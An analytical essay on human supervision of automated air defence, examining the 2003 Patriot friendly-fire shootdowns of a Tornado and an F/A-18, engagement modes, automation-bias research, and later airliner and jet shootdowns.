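Patriot fired 158 PAC-2 missiles at a little under 50 Scuds, more than three each. By some later accounts, the Army's first announced interception, on 18 January 1991, was a shot at a false target. On 25 February, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran after a Patriot battery failed to track it. Over about 100 hours of operation, a small rounding error had grown until the computer's clock was off by about a third of a second, so it looked for the Scud in the wrong place. Neither mode would have helped, because there was no track for a crew to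 approve or the computer to engage.

A low success rate would not show that automatic firing was a mistake, because the computer may have launched in time and the interceptor's warhead may then have failed. But a less effective interceptor raises the firing threshold. In the earlier example with a friendly jet at risk, the threshold is about 13% if the interceptor works 70% of the time and 53% if it works 9% of the time. If Postol and Lewis were right, an Army that believed President Bush's figure would have accepted far too much risk to its own aircraft.

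The stakes were also higher than the Scud's small warhead suggests. Saddam Hussein had threatened to fire chemical weapons at Israel, and the coalition feared that its Arab members might leave if Israel entered the war. Schwarzkopf credited Patriot with holding the coalition together. Patriot could have done this partly by reassuring people, even if it destroyed few warheads. But that would not have shown that the software was reliable.

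The war also provided little evidence of how well Patriot could tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones in an air battle, because it never had to fight Iraqi aircraft. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in a campaign of more than 100,000 coalition sorties. But Hawley mentions several anecdotal reports of close calls in automatic mode, which he attributes to errors in classification and identification.

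### Reliance on the mode after 1991

After the war, the Army was confident in automatic mode and planned to keep using it. Its 1984 guidance had warned units against the mode, but the Army now encouraged crews to trust it. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army did not fully correct the problem in software updates, and information about it did not reach the training courses or the units' procedures. Developers looked for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence and better ways to recognise aircraft that send no signal. They also assumed that operators could compensate for classification errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

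The Army then made that assumption harder to meet. According to Hawley, it lowered the experience level of Patriot crews and trained both individuals and crews less, though he gives no figures for either change. Inexperienced soldiers often held key positions in the battery and battalion control stations. Their training emphasised drills, which taught them to follow a sequence quickly but gave them little practice in questioning the computer's output. Bode and Watts see a similar change across air defence systems, whose operators moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more tasks.

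In 1992, Hawley was working on automated command systems at Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defence school. He urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but failed to persuade them. He then wrote a paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence. More than a decade later, a senior warrant officer who had investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

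That is hard to check, because Hawley and two colleagues did not publish the paper until 2005, and the published version discusses the 2003 war. His 1994 report is better evidence that he gave a warning in time. In it, he wrote that automation could make operators slow to notice an abnormal situation and, over the years, less able to take control. An Army research institute paid for that work, which included building a simulator to study how crews supervise automated defences. The contract ended for lack of funds before the planned experiments could begin.

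By 2007, Hawley also blamed his own profession. The specialists who reviewed how well Patriot suited its operators had kept concentrating on features such as controls, displays and symbols while the operators' work changed. Several of the problems that appeared in 2003 had begun to show in earlier tests, but the reviewers had not warned about them. Others often dismissed such problems as training issues that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

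## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot units returned to combat in March 2003, when an American-led coalition invaded Iraq. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board found that they had no assigned role against aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Within two weeks they had shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Patriot crews believed both times that they were firing at a missile.

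### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board shared information with the US Army's investigators and had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries.

Two Tornado bombers were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The second had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the battery's radar tracked the second Tornado. Its descent matched the flight profile that the software associated with an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's display showed one coming directly at them. The battery sent a coded identification query and received no answer. The track now met all the criteria for a hostile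 missile, and the crew fired. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. A minute is long enough for a person to take part in the decision, and waiting would have been the best use of it here. But the crew thought a missile was heading for their own radar, so waiting would have seemed dangerous.

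Accounts differ on which engagement mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew deciding to engage and then launching, which sounds like semi-automatic mode, though it does not name the mode. Hawley implies that it was automatic when he writes that a change made after this loss allowed the system to "remain in automatic engagement mode". The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". These descriptions are compatible if the computer was going to fire unless the crew objected within the minute, and the crew agreed with it and let it fire.

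FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", meaning that it was operating without its normal connection to headquarters. It could have done that in either engagement mode.

The Patriot crew could have prevented the shootdown by waiting to fire or by aborting the missile in flight. Officers at battalion headquarters might have recognised the Tornado, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado's crew had no reason to act, because they had checked their identification switches and nothing in the cockpit warned them that the equipment was not responding.

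### An American jet fires on a Patriot

On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery because he believed its radar had targeted his aircraft, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board counts this as the third fratricide incident involving Patriot, although the Patriot was the target.

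StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, the battery could for a time have fired with nobody supervising it. This account is weaker evidence than the official inquiries, and it is imprecise about at least one date, placing the F/A-18 loss a week after the Tornado loss when the gap was ten days. The US Army's public statement confirms only that an F-16 fired on a battery and that nobody was killed or injured.

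StrategyPage identifies the F-16's weapon as a HARM, an anti-radiation missile. In the published accounts of the campaign, it is the only such missile fired at a Patriot. The crew that shot down the Tornado had been right that anti-radiation missiles were a danger, but this one came from a friendly aircraft.

### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado loss, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, they apparently wanted a "second look" before the system could engage. The computer could still track, classify and choose targets in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. The commanders presumably kept automatic mode because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond.

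The table shows how the launcher setting and the engagement mode combined.

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises the shot |
| Automatic mode | No launch | Launch at any track that qualifies, unless an operator stops it |

With the launchers on standby, automatic mode looked as safe as semi-automatic mode, because in both modes nothing happened if the crew did nothing. But while an order to bring the launchers to ready only prepared the battery to fire in semi-automatic mode, it made the battery fire in automatic mode if the computer already had a target.

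The fix therefore put a person back into the sequence, but at a control meant for preparing equipment. The order to make launchers ready did not name a target, so the officer who gave it was not approving a particular shot. He also could not know what the order would do unless he knew which mode the batteries below him were in. Safeguard's release message, by contrast, explicitly granted permission to use the weapons, and nobody could have sent it merely to get them ready.

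### The F/A-18

On the night of 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk passed near Karbala, where Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced on Baghdad. More than 1,000 aircraft were flying over Iraq every day. Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, was flying one of the F/A-18s. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns.

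US Central Command, which ran the war, published a summary of its investigation in December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the Information Coordination Center, the battalion's command post, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected what its crew took for a missile, and they decided it was aimed at them and the unit they were defending. The agreement made all three groups "increasingly confident" that they were looking at the same hostile missile.

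The Post then reports that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News, which quotes the same summary more exactly, reports that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status" and that two interceptors then launched. Central Command added that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not explain how.

Hawley's account fits the second version. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot in the rush, and the first available launcher fired. According to Central Command's summary, the command post's staff had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests a more deliberate act. The published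 evidence does not settle what the director meant. Either way, because the batteries were in automatic mode, no one had to approve the shot after the order to ready the launchers.

Hawley and Central Command also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command found that the crews misidentified the aircraft as a missile, and Hawley said the same in his 2007 report. In 2017 he wrote that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. By this account, the interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found White's jet. The Post noticed that Central Command had not explained how trained operators confused an aircraft with something much faster. If Hawley's 2017 account is right, the operators did not confuse the two, because the track they were watching was not the aircraft.

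Neither investigation has published how long the crews had before the launch. Navy officials told White's father that the pilot had radioed seeing two launches, as white flashes in his night-vision equipment, and that the missiles destroyed his aircraft less than ten seconds later. To abort the missiles in that time, the director would have had to realise that they had been launched, possibly without his intending it, work out that the target was false and give the order.

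The Army's board of inquiry nevertheless recommended a formal reprimand for the director for not terminating the engagement. The board thought he had enough evidence to do so after launch. Central Command decided the case warranted no disciplinary action. Hawley calls the board's view hindsight bias, and the timing supports him. The realistic chances to stop the shot came earlier. The director could have asked about the mode before giving the order, or a battery crew could have pointed out that their system would fire as soon as they obeyed it.

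### Two in eleven, or two in millions

Hawley reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles and two were fratricides, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board gives a figure of nine engagements because it counts only those against ballistic missiles. Adding the two shootdowns, which the Board discusses separately, gives Hawley's 11. The Board counts three fratricide incidents to Hawley's two because it includes the F-16's attack on the Patriot. Hawley's 2017 essay describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, although the battery that fired at the Tornado had classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

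Other counts differ a little. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims nine interceptions out of nine, while the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. NBC News quoted Central Command officials as saying that Patriots intercepted at least 10 of the 17 missiles Iraq fired at Kuwait. It also reported that the United States fired 22 Patriots, which would average two for each of 11 engagements.

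The Defense Science Board focused more on how many friendly aircraft the batteries could have shot at. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Board counted up to 40 American and 22 allied Patriot fire units, or about 60 in all (the Army's figure is 54). If all 60 had observed every sortie, they would have made almost 2.5 million observations of friendly aircraft.

| What the two wrong shots are compared with | Number | Error rate |
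|---|---|---|
| Engagements by American Patriot units | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Sorties multiplied by 60 batteries | 2,460,000 | 1 in 1,230,000 |

The last error rate is too low, because no battery could observe the whole sky over eight countries. If the average flight had passed five batteries, the rate would be about one wrong shot in 100,000 friendly tracks. Even the rate per sortie is uncertain, because it is based on only two events. If the errors were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 6,000 sorties to one in 170,000. If interference created the missile track in the second case, only one friendly track was misclassified. The second error should then be measured against the number of false tracks, which nobody has published.

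These rates also exclude every friendly aircraft that the system mislabelled but no one fired at. They therefore measure the software, the crews and the rules together, and we can infer little from them about how often the software alone was wrong.

The 18% and the one in 20,500 are based on the same two shots. Patriot could be right about nearly every friendly aircraft and still be wrong in almost a fifth of its engagements, because it faced only nine enemy missiles in about 30 days. Under the invented figures used earlier for a conventional missile, a commander should fire at a track that is 82% likely to be hostile if a two-seat jet is at risk, but hold fire if an airliner is. So the 18% alone does not prove that the crews fired too readily.

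Nine of the ten engagements against targets that Patriot labelled as ballistic missiles were correct, but the only one against a supposed anti-radiation missile was wrong. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it fits the British Board's view that Patriot's rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles was much too loose. Commanders had good evidence for trusting the ballistic missile label, but hardly any for trusting the anti-radiation missile label.

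### What the mode caused and what it did not

The Tornado's crew would probably still have died if both batteries had been in semi-automatic mode. The Patriot operators saw a hostile symbol, got no answer to their query, and had a minute to think and rules that allowed them to fire. They were willing to shoot, so requiring an extra button press would not have corrected their mistake.

White would have had a better chance in semi-automatic mode. An order to ready the launchers would not have fired anything, and somebody would have had to authorise the shot separately. The director would have had another look, if he really wanted one. He might still have approved the launch, since two batteries and his own command post agreed. But automatic mode made a clear difference only in this loss, where it combined with a safety measure that commanders had introduced after the other loss.

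The remaining causes would have been dangerous in either mode. The American and British findings on the Tornado ranked them differently. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that Patriot misidentified the aircraft because its transponder had failed, and that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures without negligence. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The RAF Board listed eight contributory factors, most of which concerned Patriot or how the coalition had organised the airspace.

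The identification equipment failed, and the RAF Board thought the most likely cause was a power failure in the Tornado's transponder. Ground crew had checked the encrypted channel, Mode 4, before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. Patriot could also have queried the aircraft on Mode 1, an unencrypted channel that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery. The Board counted the missing codes as a separate cause, though they would have mattered only if the fault left Mode 1 working, since a transponder without power cannot answer on any channel.

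A track's failure to answer an electronic identification query was weak evidence that it was an enemy. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, the system that sent these queries, had "performed very poorly" in the war and in many earlier training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the Army, in a briefing on lessons from the war, also rated electronic identification as having "low reliability". Because there were so few enemy missiles and so many friendly flights, most tracks that didn't reply were likely to be friendly.

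The battery that shot down the Tornado also lacked a data link. The RAF Board thought the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder if they had been able to see the wider air picture. The Defense Science Board reported more generally that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft did not have the links and software to routinely share and match their tracks, although people tended to assume they did. It said a battery could be "very much alone".

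The second loss complicates this argument for better links. The two batteries and the command post were in contact, which made them more confident in the same mistake. A second Patriot radar is a poor check on the first if the same interference or software can mislead both. A flight plan, a different type of radar or a controller who was talking to White would have been a better check.

The classification rules made the Tornado look hostile even before its transponder failed to answer. Engineers had written very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, to cover the many types available worldwide. The RAF Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The rules of engagement added no further test, so a crew was permitted to fire on a friendly aircraft that met the criteria and was wrongly classified as a missile.

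Airspace planners could have kept the Tornado out of that position. It was following the published speeds and heights for its return, but the people who set them had not accounted for the Patriots' locations or range. There was a special procedure for aircraft with broken transponders, but the crew had no reason to use it because they did not know that theirs was broken.

Training is the hardest cause to separate from the automatic mode, because it determined how the crews used the time the mode left them. The RAF Board found the same emphasis on speed and trust in the system that Hawley describes. It also found that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats, with little attention to threats specific to Iraq or to spotting false alarms. The board described the crew as fully trained, while a British press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database called them inexperienced,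 and both may be true. The US Army's board, which Hawley quotes, blamed the training standard itself and thought Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

### What the inquiries recommended

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success and did not ask the Army to give up automation. It accepted that a heavy missile attack would need a largely automatic protocol, but objected that the Army had used that protocol in a war with fewer than one engagement every three days. The defences were never saturated, which would have been the best reason for automatic fire. Individual missiles were still somewhat demanding targets, because they had short ranges and the coalition wanted to hit them high up in case they carried chemical warheads.

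The Board recommended that the Army give operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. Extracts from the full report, quoted by Hawley, put this more plainly. The Board wanted Patriot to move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and crews to practise on confusing scenarios with unbriefed surprises. The Board also told the Pentagon to find and fix the faults in Mode 4, share information better between air defence systems and set up safe return corridors for aircraft. It expected future wars to be harder, with Patriot fighting aircraft and missiles at the same time.

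The British recommendations dealt mainly with the aircraft and the airspace. The RAF Board asked for research into how the Tornado's transponder could fail and for closer co-ordination between flight planners and those who ran operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should exchange a test query with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every kind of failure. Either of these two additions might have saved the Tornado without any change to Patriot.

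The U.S. Army's information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (September 2003) listed training and interoperability, the ability of different units to work together and exchange data, as possible contributors to the friendly fire. By December 2004, the Army had put satellite radios in battalion command posts to connect them with the higher headquarters that controlled identification and engagement, and had changed the software to classify and match tracks better. Both changes addressed real causes of the losses, but the Army's announcement of them did not mention any change to the engagement modes.

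### Losing the authority to fire

The quickest response came during the war from the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units. Hawley writes that after the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force withdrew all the units' authority to engage, even in self-defence. A battery could then fire only if the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot.

This change concerned release authority and left the software as it was. Its purpose was sensible because an Air Force controller could know about friendly flights that a Patriot crew could not see. A controller with a minute to spare might well have saved the Tornado. But a battery facing a ballistic missile often has too little time to request permission and get an answer, and Hawley concludes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

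Within about ten days, the coalition had gone from letting a battery fire on a doubtful label to a rule that might prevent it from firing at a real missile. The Air Force applied the restriction to every kind of target, although the record for ballistic missiles was much better than for anti-radiation missiles. It could have banned only self-defence shots at supposed anti-radiation missiles and given up little protection. But that narrower rule would not have saved White, because the crews had labelled his track a ballistic missile. To prevent a repeat of his case without disarming the batteries, commanders would have had to ensure that readying a launcher could not fire it.

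The blanket restriction did no visible harm because, by luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. All nine engagements came in the first two weeks of a campaign that lasted about a month. If Iraq had kept up that pace, the batteries would have faced about as many missiles again. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017, and the Air Force still held authority over any Patriot shot.

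## What human supervision adds, and where it fails

The restrictions on Patriot in 2003 relied on a person to catch the computer's mistakes. In automatic mode, the operator has to notice a wrong engagement without being prompted, and then stop it. In semi-automatic mode, the system presents each target to him, and he has to judge it correctly. Psychologists have studied both tasks in the laboratory, and several shootdowns show how people have made the second kind of judgment in combat.

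### Watching for a rare mistake

After the 2003 losses, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. Hawley quotes him describing their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Psychologists had studied the boredom of monitoring work since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth why radar operators missed signals. He had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and respond whenever it made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. A telephone call partway through restored their accuracy for a while.

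Mackworth's volunteers watched the dial alone, whereas a Patriot operator shares the job with a machine that is nearly always right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested that arrangement with 40 people in a simple flight simulator. In four half-hour sessions, the participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low in some conditions and alternated between the two every ten minutes in others. After about 20 minutes, people working with the constant routine detected substantially fewer of its failures than people working with the alternating one.

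When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, no matter how the reliability varied. This suggests that when they had other tasks, they could still recognise a failure but had turned their attention to the work that nobody else was doing. A Patriot crew in automatic mode also has radios to answer and equipment to look after. The Army could assign one operator only to watch for wrong engagements, but Mackworth's results suggest that the operator would need relief after about half an hour.

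Commanders could also keep operators alert by inserting artificial errors, since people watched more carefully when the routine's reliability changed. This is reasonable in a simulator but would be dangerous on a live system, as NORAD found in 1979 when simulated data in its computers looked like a Soviet attack.

Real failures are much rarer than the ones in these experiments. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, whether they had one simple task or several demanding ones. Those with one complex task did equally well in both periods.

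Even one failure in half an hour is far more frequent than the wrong shots of 2003. About 60 American and allied batteries served for roughly 30 days and fired two wrong shots, or one for every 900 days of a battery's service. At that rate, an average crew could have fought for more than two years before its battery fired one. No laboratory has tested attention over such a long period, and the crew would have had hundreds of days of evidence that it could trust the system.

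### Getting back into the loop

An operator who notices something odd still has to work out what is happening. Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is nearby, what it means and what will probably happen next. An operator who controls each engagement builds this awareness as he works, because he must check a track's height, speed and identity before acting. In automatic mode, the computer does those checks for him. If he then doubts a label, he has to find out which track the computer is engaging and why, recall which friendly aircraft are nearby, decide whether the computer is wrong and use the right control.

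Hawley says Vane's "one minute of panic" was a crew trying to do this. Simulator sessions can help operators keep up skills they seldom use, but it is hard to train them for the extreme situations in which they are most needed.

Hawley calls the result the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. A person must step in at a few critical points because the machine is not reliable enough to work alone. But the machine is reliable enough that the person spends most of his time doing little, which leaves him badly prepared for those points. Hawley therefore regards mistakes like those of 2003 as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complex system inevitably produces.

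In this middle ground, making the machine more accurate may not reduce the number of wrong engagements that go ahead. Suppose a system starts 20 wrong engagements in every 1,000 and its wary operators stop 60% of them, so eight go ahead. Engineers then halve the error rate to 10 in every 1,000. If the operators relax and stop only 20% of those, eight still go ahead.

Hawley's argument does not show that the middle ground is worse than manual control in every task. A crew working entirely by hand would let many ballistic missiles through, while a partly reliable system with an inattentive crew would stop some of them. The middle ground is most dangerous when commanders accept extra risk because they believe the operator will catch errors.

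The operator can also stop correct shots. Suppose a system would fire 1,000 times and be wrong ten times, and its operator stops half the wrong shots and 2% of the right ones. He prevents five mistakes and about 20 good interceptions. Under the invented figures used earlier for a conventional missile, each good interception saves 16 lives. If the wrong shots would have hit two-seat jets, he saves ten lives and loses about 320. If they would have hit airliners carrying 200 people each, he saves 1,000 lives and still loses about 320. Supervision of a very accurate system is therefore most valuable where a mistake would be catastrophic, and elsewhere an operator should intervene only on strong evidence.

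American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley says nobody has clearly defined the term, and that officials accept little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting the requirement. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He is no longer sure what adequate training for the job would be.

### Judging a machine's recommendation

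An operator who must approve each shot is prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task that resembles part of an air defence operator's job. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

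People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because people had little reason to prefer their own judgement to the adviser's. In the practice rounds, they correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, little better than guessing. The experiment is better evidence of how readily people defer to a machine than of how often they are wrong to do so.

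In a later experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguished right AI advice from wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for the comparison group. These switches to a wrong answer occurred in 3.9% and 9.0%, respectively, of all the easier rounds with AI advice.

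The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice compared with 52% for the public. The difference in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for this. But the two surveys were three years apart and people were not randomly assigned to West Point, so Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military training caused the difference.

The 8% also leaves out cadets who misidentified the aircraft at first and then received advice that agreed with them. If the cadets did as well as they had in practice, 23% would have been wrong before they saw any advice. Adding the 8% who switched suggests that about 31% would end up wrong when the machine was wrong. The earlier comparison of the two modes assumed that an operator would approve only 10% of the innocent tracks he checked. If he approved 31% instead, and a friendly jet was at risk in light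 traffic, automatic mode would be better once about 50% of recommended targets were hostile, down from 56%. So even an operator who erred this often would be worth having when more than half of the recommended targets were not hostile.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to AI. The analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. It covers 516 rounds, and one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice in total, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions. A cadet who was already right and kept that answer would therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

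Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser was well tested, while the description made little difference to the public. This result applies directly to how armies describe weapons to their crews. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but the Army's assurances about Patriot before 2003 would have misled careful soldiers who believed them.

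The experiment could not test whether people notice an error when nobody asks them to decide, so it is more relevant to semi-automatic mode than to automatic mode. Its participants also did not have to worry that a missile might be about to hit them.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system can fire automatically, but the captain authorised these missiles. His ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier.

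The airliner had taken off about seven minutes before the launch. According to the Navy's investigation, the captain decided to fire a little under four minutes after learning that it might be a threat. His crew told him that it was a military aircraft descending towards them, but it was an airliner and it was climbing.

Later accounts disagree about the computer's part in the shootdown. Kania writes that Aegis identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to question it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft and that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Kania's account makes the shootdown a case of automation bias, but if the later paper is right, the crew would have done better to rely on the computer.

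The Navy's investigation supports the second account of the aircraft's height, because the recorded data showed the aircraft climbing throughout. The evidence about its identity was less clear-cut. The airliner was sending a civilian transponder code, but an operator also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had left. The equipment had received accurate signals, but the crew wrongly attributed the military code to the airliner. Kania also mentions the complexity of the displays, which could help explain why a stressed crew misread good data.

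The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides was watching the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. A person could therefore reach the right answer with the information available, but this captain was not the one deciding whether to fire.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected the United States to strike back.

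Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the unit's crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar, which left its bearings wrong by about 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the approval his orders required, about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft. When it kept flying, he fired again about 30 seconds later. An Iranian general said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had only ten seconds to decide.

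According to the account, a person chose to fire, so the system was in manual or semi-automatic operation. The account comes from the state whose forces were responsible, and Canada and Ukraine criticised it as incomplete. If it is broadly right, an automatic mode would have used the same false bearings. The required second approval could have prevented the shot, because officers at a command centre might have known about the departure. But an approval rule protects aircraft only if operators hold fire when they get no answer.

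### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s based on the aircraft carrier it was escorting, the Harry S. Truman. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other. Janes reported that nobody died or suffered major injuries. The carrier's group had entered the Red Sea about a week before and had just made its first strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships there.

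According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had identified the jet, which was carrying equipment to refuel other aircraft, as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The Houthis had fired several drones and cruise missiles at the cruiser's group that day, and the jet's pilot thought the cruiser's missile was heading for one of those until it turned towards him.

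The title of Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) suggests roughly how much time was involved, though the five minutes may cover the whole episode rather than the captain's decision. The Navy's 152-page investigation treats the shot as his choice. Task & Purpose quotes its finding that his decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it.

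Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day and that its secure communications often lost their connection, but the investigators did not blame the incident on a single equipment fault. The cruiser had also operated with the carrier group on only seven of 45 days. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little training together, poor cohesion across the group and, on the cruiser, a lack of "forceful backup", the sailors' term for speaking up firmly when a superior seems to be making a mistake.

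AP described a carrier crew stressed by regular missile attacks and commanders under pressure from other demands. But according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), officials repeatedly said the shootdown and the group's three other mishaps were preventable despite the pressure.

| Case | Who decided to fire | Time available | Main error |
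|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The ship's captain | A little under four minutes | The crew misread the airliner's identity and height |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | The operator, without the approval he needed | About 45 seconds | The radar's bearings were wrong and his message did not get through |
| F/A-18, 2024 | The ship's captain | Probably a few minutes | The crew took returning jets for cruise missiles |

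### Would another mode have prevented them?

Requiring a person to approve each shot did not prevent any of these shootdowns. The captain of the Vincennes, whose decision time is the best documented, had several minutes and a large crew. So removing the automatic mode would not be enough to make a weapon safe. But these cases do not show that human approval is useless. Investigators report on aircraft that crews shot down, while an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation may leave no public record. Without knowing how often that happens, nobody can calculate how many wrong shots human approval prevents.

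It is also hard to say whether automatic mode would have done better. If the Vincennes had been set to fire only at aircraft descending towards it, the computer's correct height data could have spared the airliner. But if the computer had relied on the identity the crew assigned, it would have started from the same mistake. Automatic firing removes the final human decision, but a system that uses human labels can still act on earlier human errors.

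In two of these cases, the person who decided on the first shot repeated the mistake. The Iranian operator fired again because the aircraft was still flying, and the Gettysburg fired at a second friendly jet. Nothing had corrected the belief that justified the first shot, so it justified the second as well.

Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control that help to explain these failures. The operator has to understand how the system works and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice of target. The Vincennes's captain had a false picture of the situation, and the Iranian operator did not know that his radar was misaligned. Both needed an independent source of information and enough time to consult it, and another manual control would have helped them little.

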